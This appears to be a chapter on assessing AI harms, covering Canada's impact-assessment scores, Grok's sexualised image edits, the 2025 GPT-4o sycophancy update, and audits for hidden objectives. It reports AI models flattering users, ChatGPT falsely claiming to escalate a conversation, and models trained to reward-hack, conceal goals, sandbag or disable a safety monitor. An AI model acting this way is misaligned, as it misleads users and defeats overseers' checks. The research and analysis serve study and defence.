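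The assistant is probably generative, although the assessment never uses that word. The department listed "content generation" among the system's capabilities. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also lists a "Virtual Assistant" pilot from the same department for the same kind of backlog, and tags it as generative.

The department used the earlier version of the form and got a raw score of 54. Questions about data added 31 points, questions about impact 15 and questions about the project 8, while questions about the algorithm added none. The department's 38 points for countermeasures qualified it for the 15% deduction, which lowered the score to 46 and put the system at Level II.

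Several of the answers are doubtful. The department answered "no" when asked whether the algorithmic process would be difficult to interpret or explain, perhaps because the assistant shows agents the steps behind each recommendation. But if a language model writes those steps, they may not describe how it reached the recommendation. The steps still help agents check the recommendation against the rules, but they do not make the model less opaque.

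The department's answers about impact are stranger. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, which added two points to the risk score, even though the effect it described was a benefit: the assistant would spare staff tedious work and improve their job satisfaction. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point, and explained this by discussing efficiency savings, without mentioning that a wrong recommendation might leave an employee underpaid. It also expected any impact to be brief because agents can correct mistakes, although every case the assistant handled had already been open for more than a year.

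Two answers contradict each other as worded. In the data section, the department said the assistant would connect to other IT systems, which added four points. Under privacy, it earned a point by saying that information would stay within a closed system with no connections to any other system.

Correcting the answer about economic interests would barely change the total. If that question has the same scale as the one about health, a rating of "moderate" would have added one more point, while having images and videos among the inputs added four. The score is thus more sensitive to file formats than to whether an error leaves someone without their full pay.

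The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out more probing questions. Departments must now explain how they chose each impact rating, say whether any group will suffer most, and consider what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. They must also say whether they have a process for detecting changes in performance. The new form still describes language models poorly. Its examples of a "generative" model are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, which are much older statistical methods for sorting cases into categories, so a department could tick that option for either a chatbot or a simple spam filter.

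The pay project has continued. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes an assessment published in March for the launch of a Compensation Virtual Assistant. This tool searches approved policies and writes summaries with links to the original documents. The links help guard against invented rules, but only if advisers open them.

### Why the score is not a probability

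The housing system's score of 43.8% is the share of the available points that the department's answers earned, after the deduction. It is not the probability that the system will harm someone. The percentage depends on weights that officials chose, so a score of 60% does not mean that a system is twice as dangerous as one with 30%.

The form also has no question about how often the system gives a wrong answer. Suppose one version of the housing tool makes a wrong recommendation in 1 case in 1,000, and another in 1 case in 20. With 20,000 applications a year, the first would make 20 wrong recommendations and the second 1,000, but a department could give the same answers for both and get the same score. Departments also have to test their systems, separately from the form, and those tests could reveal the difference.

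The Treasury Board instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know the answer, so missing knowledge can lower the score. This is a poor rule for opaque systems, because a department that buys access to a commercial language model may not know whether the training data contain biases that matter for its clients. The revised form lets departments answer "unsure" to that question and explain why, which at least records the gap. A more cautious rule would assign the highest score until the department had evidence for a lower one. That would put some harmless systems through unnecessary reviews, but it would give departments and suppliers a reason to find the missing information.

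Like the risk matrix, the score is best defended as a way to sort systems, not to calculate their risk. The Canadian government could test this sorting by comparing systems' levels with the errors, complaints and reversed decisions that follow. If Level III systems caused no more of these problems than Level I systems, the form would need new weights.

### Assessments without a score

The European Union has taken a different approach. Article 27 of its AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act already requires developers of such systems to manage risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report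 from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, says Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring and some kinds of insurance.

These organisations must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The assessment has no total score, so good record-keeping cannot offset a threat to someone's rights, but the lack of a score also makes it harder to compare two assessments or to notice that an organisation has treated a serious system lightly.

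Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Act's high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits or credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 27 covers the listed uses, so its new date is 2 December 2027.

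Organisations elsewhere can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025. It gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, whom to involve and what to record, and it includes a template. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Organisations can adapt the guidance to an image generator or a writing assistant, but the standard does not require them to follow it.

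### Sexualised images made with Grok

None of these assessments was designed for a social network that gives an image generator to millions of people. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy for users to alter pictures on the site with Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the original.

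The relevant European law was the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create for society, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. They must consider how severe and how likely these risks are, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

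The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. It suspected that X had not properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the site. It also questioned whether X had prepared a special risk assessment before the launch and sent it to the Commission, which the Commission believed the law required. The Commission said the risks appeared to have materialised and exposed people in the EU to serious harm. It had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and those documents should help show what the company knew and when.

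X's main response came before the proceedings opened. On 9 January, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. The company said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

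Opening proceedings does not establish that X broke the law. The Commission can close the case, accept binding commitments from the company, or find a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It has no fixed deadline. It must decide, among other things, whether the change to Grok was likely to have a "critical impact". The platform must first make that judgement itself, much as a Canadian department decides whether its own update is significant. A company can therefore avoid an assessment by underestimating the impact of a change.

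### Estimating the number of images from a sample

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in that time, too many to examine individually, so the researchers took a random sample of 20,000 and used software to help classify them. They counted 12,995 as sexualised, or about 65%, including 101 that appeared to show children. Applying the same shares to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

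If *p* is the share found in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin of sampling error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of samples of this size would give a share within that margin of the true share. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way, which is 1% of the estimate. The figure for children is less precise because it comes from 101 images. Its margin is about 20% of the estimate, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

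Classification mistakes could distort the estimate more than sampling error. If the researchers' software wrongly marked 5% of harmless images as sexualised and made no other mistakes, the estimate would be too high by about 85,000 images. That is nearly three times the sampling margin, and a larger sample would not correct it.

The definition of a sexualised image matters even more. The New York Times examined about 4.4 million of Grok's images from a nine-day period and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The campaign group's count also included men and children. The gap between 41% and the group's 65% is about 36 times the sampling margin. The group's estimate also doesn't show how many images altered photographs of real people without their consent, because some may have shown invented people or the users themselves. Both estimates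 still exceed a million sexualised images in less than two weeks.

### What an assessment could have done before the launch

X could have foreseen the harm, even though it could not have taken this sample before the images existed. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, had caused a public outcry in 2019, and many imitators followed. In a competent assessment, X would have identified anyone with a photograph on the platform as a possible victim, noted that the harm is hard to reverse once people have copied an image, and made somebody responsible for preventing it. The obvious countermeasure was to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, which X announced about two weeks after the images began to spread widely.

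X could also have measured part of the probability. Suppose testers had asked Grok 500 times to undress the person in a photograph, and it had complied 400 times. X would have known that about 80% of such requests would succeed, but not how many people would make them. It could still have made a low guess, such as that 1 in 100 of the 4.6 million images began with such a request. At an 80% success rate, those requests would have produced about 37,000 abusive images in 11 days. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would not have weakened the case for fixing the problem before launch.

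An impact assessment is most useful for generative AI when the harm is serious, the misuse is familiar and a countermeasure is available. The assessor often can't estimate how many people will misuse a system, but in these cases may not need to. An assessment is much less useful when the developer has to choose between two uncertain harms, or when nobody has seen the misuse before.

### Whether organisations should assess themselves

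Critics of self-assessment point out that the organisation answering the questions usually wants to use the system. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), Data & Society's study of impact assessments in several fields, finds promise in a method that records harms and identifies who is responsible for remedying them. But it warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures, which can leave people who suffer harm with no effective way to contest it. The department assessing the pay assistant, for example, planned to consult unions, but its answers describe the benefits to compensation staff in far more detail than the possible losses to the employees whose pay is at stake. It also answered "no" when asked whether those employees would have a process for challenging a decision.

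Official oversight has been fairly light. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance with the directive, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported in August 2024 that departments did not have to work with the Secretariat's team on their assessments. The official in charge said the assessments had improved but still varied in quality.

Defenders of self-assessment have a practical case. A department knows its clients, data and procedures better than an outsider does, and it can change the design before the system is finished. Sending every small tool to an independent assessor would be slow and expensive. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper written while the framework was being developed, argues that impact assessments support informed decisions, help organisations comply with the law and can increase public confidence.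 It adds that an assessment can limit an organisation's liability by serving as evidence of due diligence. This gives managers a reason to take the work seriously, but it may also tempt them to produce a document that will look good in court.

Publication is a stronger argument for the Canadian system. Anyone can read the pay assistant's answers, add up the points and notice that two answers conflict, which outsiders could not have done if the department had kept the form private. The directive also requires outside peer review for systems at Levels II, III and IV, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). Level I systems are exempt, and departments calculate the level themselves, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the reviewer who might have noticed the error.

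Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would make this harder to get away with. If a tenth of them were scored too low, a reviewer who checked 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. But an annual audit can come months after a new function is released, and Grok posted millions of images in 11 days. For such a change, a regulator needs the assessment before the launch, with enough time and staff to read it.

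## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the harm its tests missed

OpenAI tests each update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in several ways before releasing it. In April 2025, an update did well enough in these tests for OpenAI to release it on a service with about 500 million weekly users. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Unlike X, which may have added Grok's image editing without a proper risk assessment, OpenAI had done a good deal of checking. But it relied most on a measure of what users liked, which included flattery.

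Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model affirms what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is false or unwise.

### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI makes such updates by fine-tuning a model on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

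The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, had given the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

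| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | Staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
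| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and the company had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Their New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

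Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing.

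OpenAI then had to choose between good A/B test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it launched the update. The testers had no figures to support their concerns, and some of their complaints were about tone and style, which a manager could easily dismiss as a matter of taste. But the testers were judging whether the answers were good for users, while the A/B tests measured whether users enjoyed them.

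### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

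The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, so the company knew it was returning users to a version with a milder form of the same problem.

An A/B test can miss this kind of drift because it usually compares a new version only with the current one. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each made flattery 5% more common, no single update would look alarming, but flattery would end up 28% more common than at the start. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

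### Why approval can rise along with harm

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If every agreeing answer scores *a* and every correction scores *c*, the share that agree after idealised training is

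*p*e^(*βa*) / (*p*e^(*βa*) + (1 − *p*)e^(*βc*))

where *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement becomes more common if *a* is greater than *c* and less common if it is smaller.

These invented figures show how adding a new signal could reverse the direction of training. Let *p* be 30% and *β* be 5. The primary signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, but user feedback scores agreement three points higher. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, corrections lead by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), and training cuts the agreeing share from 30% to 14%. If feedback has 30% of the weight, agreement leads by 0.2 points, and the share rises to 54%. An engineer who tested a small increase in feedback separately might see no problem, even though the combined update could make training favor agreement.

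People seem to reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. A company that tracked only the quality ratings would have recorded an improvement and missed the other effects.

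In the final version, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, participants could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones because both seemed equally neutral. In one example, a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. Users who don't notice flattery can't penalise it. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do just after the chat, not what they did later, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

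Evidence from real conversations supports this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to classify conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the AI's guidance against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Users rate the chatbot lower when they notice the harm, but they may never notice that it has misled them.

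Training on preferences is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. Selecting the answers it scored highest changed the rate of disempowering answers little. Other signals can offset users' preference for agreement, as OpenAI's primary signal apparently did before April.

### How many users show signs of distress

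In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. The numbers of people below are based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

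| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People implied | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added together. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially, because small differences in how something so rare is measured can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, the first row would now represent about 700,000 people and each of the others about 1.5 million.

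If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress without it and some may have found it helpful. To measure the harm, OpenAI would need to know how similar people fared with a less sycophantic chatbot or with none.

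Outside experts suspect that the company is understating the danger. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Most of them would show no sign in a given week, so the 0.07% figure does not include everyone at risk. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases show that the harm can be grave, but a search by journalists can't show how common it is.

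Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. The closeness to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who showed certain signs, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and looked largely at what the chatbot did. Their classifier came within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

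OpenAI also estimated that, after an update that October, its newer model GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5. However, they agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree about 50% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on whose judgement one accepts.

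### Why most alarms about a rare sign are false

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease. The announcement gives no error rates for OpenAI's detector, so suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show a sign and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users show the sign, screening a million users would produce these results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
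| Sign present | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Sign absent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | **11,335** | **988,665** | **1,000,000** |

About 88% of the alarms are false, even though the detector classifies 99% of users correctly. Healthy users outnumber the others by 666 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To make half the alarms correct, OpenAI would have to cut that rate to about 0.14%.

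With 800 million users, the detector would raise about 9.1 million alarms a week. If reviewers spent five minutes on each alarm, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time staff to do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

How sensitive a detector should be depends on what happens after an alarm. If ChatGPT only answers more gently or mentions a helpline, a false alarm does little harm, so it makes sense to catch as many cases as possible. Alerting a parent or the police is much more intrusive and requires stronger evidence. A company could use a sensitive detector to trigger the milder responses and require a second check before alerting anyone.

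False alarms also explain why OpenAI was cautious about its percentages. In the example, the detector flags 1.13% of users, and an analyst who knows both error rates can calculate that the true share is 0.15%. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply a true share of only 0.04%, and the estimate of 0.15% would be almost four times too high.

### Staged release and conditions for withdrawal

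In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then expands the release in steps. OpenAI's A/B test was a first stage of this kind, but the update then reached everyone in about a day. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of hundreds of millions. Those users would probably have noticed the flattery, because it appeared in ordinary answers, unlike a rare failure that no test input triggers.

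OpenAI had enough users to detect small changes in serious harm. Suppose an update raised the weekly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. With a perfect detector, the company would need about 290,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the imperfect detector above, it would need about 2.5 million per group, or 0.5% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. At that time, however, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A larger A/B test would therefore have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the harm.

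After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the main mistakes of April. But volunteers are likely to be keen users, like the civil servants who first signed up for Assist, and may not include the people flattery harms most.

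OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's objection must be to stop a launch, or what result would make it withdraw a model. Deciding this in advance matters because companies face pressure to keep a popular update. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

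A company could commit in writing to pausing a release if reviewers find the model endorsing a dangerous or delusional belief in more than 50 of 10,000 sampled conversations. Any version it falls back on should meet the same limit, which the March version of GPT-4o might not have done. If the true rate were a safe 40 in 10,000, about one weekly sample in 20 would still exceed the limit by chance, so the company should respond to a first breach by pausing the release while reviewers examine a second sample. The exact limit would be partly arbitrary, but with such a rule, the testers would have had a number to support their unease, and their managers would have had to explain in writing why they were overriding it.

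### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Even a well-designed A/B test can end before the harm begins. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, a Canadian named Allan Brooks began to believe that he had made a world-changing discovery, and ChatGPT encouraged him for nearly a month. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. These tools can protect users only if OpenAI runs them on live conversations and acts on the results. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI.

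A single answer in such an exchange can look harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' long-term well-being, cites families who found that users had taken ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for a delusion. Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations with the potential to distort reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a belief that developed over weeks of separate chats.

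OpenAI has since tried to address this. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes its "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those involving possible harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement might mean a rise from 20% safe to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The company must also keep sensitive notes about users, some of whom it will have flagged by mistake. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not the slow growth of a delusion like Brooks's.

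Outside testers remained critical in the autumn of 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested the teenage version extensively and found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that a safeguard failed to warn parents as intended. In the earlier table's terms, those are missed cases, and a company that raises its threshold to avoid false alarms will have more of them.

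*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the cases linked to chatbots were first episodes of psychosis. Most of these patients therefore had no earlier diagnosis of psychosis to disclose, so a safeguard that relied on users disclosing one would have missed them.

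## Searching for planted hidden objectives in language models

A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquires in training and that, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, is not visible in its ordinary behaviour. Testers could read thousands of answers without seeing any sign of it. Nobody knows which models have such goals, so nobody knows how often developers overlook them. Researchers therefore plant hidden objectives in models, do not tell the auditors what they are, and count how often the auditors find them.

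### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to engage in reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward, for example by flattering users to get a thumbs-up. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

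The experiment used two techniques that later auditors have adopted. Both work because training a chatbot to conceal something mainly affects what it writes as the assistant. In user persona sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model raw text to continue. Either can bring out information that the model would not reveal in a normal conversation.

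Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to establish a 75% detection rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, even if we treat the teams as a random sample of auditors. All four also searched the same model for the same objective, so the result can't show how they would do with a different one. Repeating the game is difficult because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

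### 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or withholding information from users who might harm animals.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model.

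Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which made them too easy to audit. To train the models to conceal their behaviours, the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and a second model to rewrite the answers without anything revealing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and gave others stronger training that also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

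The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
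|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | A second model sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes many first words that the audited model's answers must start with | 51.6% |
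| None | The agent only chats | 35.5% |
| Any of the three above without a helper | The agent has to write its own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations that another automated auditor has held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made the difference because the agent used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion but no helper, the agent never tried text completion. Petri's transcripts seem to have distracted it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without Petri, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. But agents with Petri were better at finding one behaviour familiar from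 GPT-4o, deferring to users who are wrong. They found it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted with the model.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only on the known tests. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of a good hypothesis, since confirming one is fairly easy.

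Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a new commercial model would not know which of these groups it resembled, if either.

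In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, and the audit exposed them. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled it by making its functions return empty results. Anthropic names the focus on overt sabotage as the main limitation. A model that deliberately did slightly worse work than it could would be much harder to catch, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which chat access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

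### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden objective. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have one. An audit that finds 58% of hidden objectives and raises no false alarms would miss 42 of these and correctly clear the other 900 models. A clean result would therefore lower the probability from 10% to 42 in 942, or about 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little.

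Repeating the audit might help. If every run has an independent 58% chance of success, two runs will together miss only 18% of hidden objectives. But if the audit always finds the same 58% and never finds the rest, a second run adds nothing. AuditBench shows a mixture. The agent with ordinary chat found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but on one set of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. For that bias, a different tool is more useful than another run, since text completion with a helper found it in 15 of 16.

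The detection rate for commercial models may be lower than in these experiments, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short, narrow course of training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually. The rate could also be higher, since a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better. The 10% starting figure is a guess, and no auditing game can supply it.

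### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Auditors look for a cause, such as an objective. A developer can also ask the simpler question of how often the model will do something unacceptable. If *n* tests produce no failures, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the tests are a random sample of real use.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that all *n* tests are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would be even less likely than that. So

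(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model a billion times, the tests are compatible with anything from no failures to about 300,000. The developer would need about three billion clean tests to lower the upper limit to one expected failure in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day.

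The calculation assumes that grading catches every failure. If the grading software catches only half, the bound doubles to 600,000 failures.

A larger problem is that test prompts rarely match real ones. Suppose 1% of real uses are very long conversations, the model fails in a tenth of these and nowhere else, and every test is short. The developer could run 10,000 tests or 10 million and see no failures. A billion real uses would still produce a million failures, more than three times the supposed upper limit. Running more short tests would lower that limit and make it more misleading.

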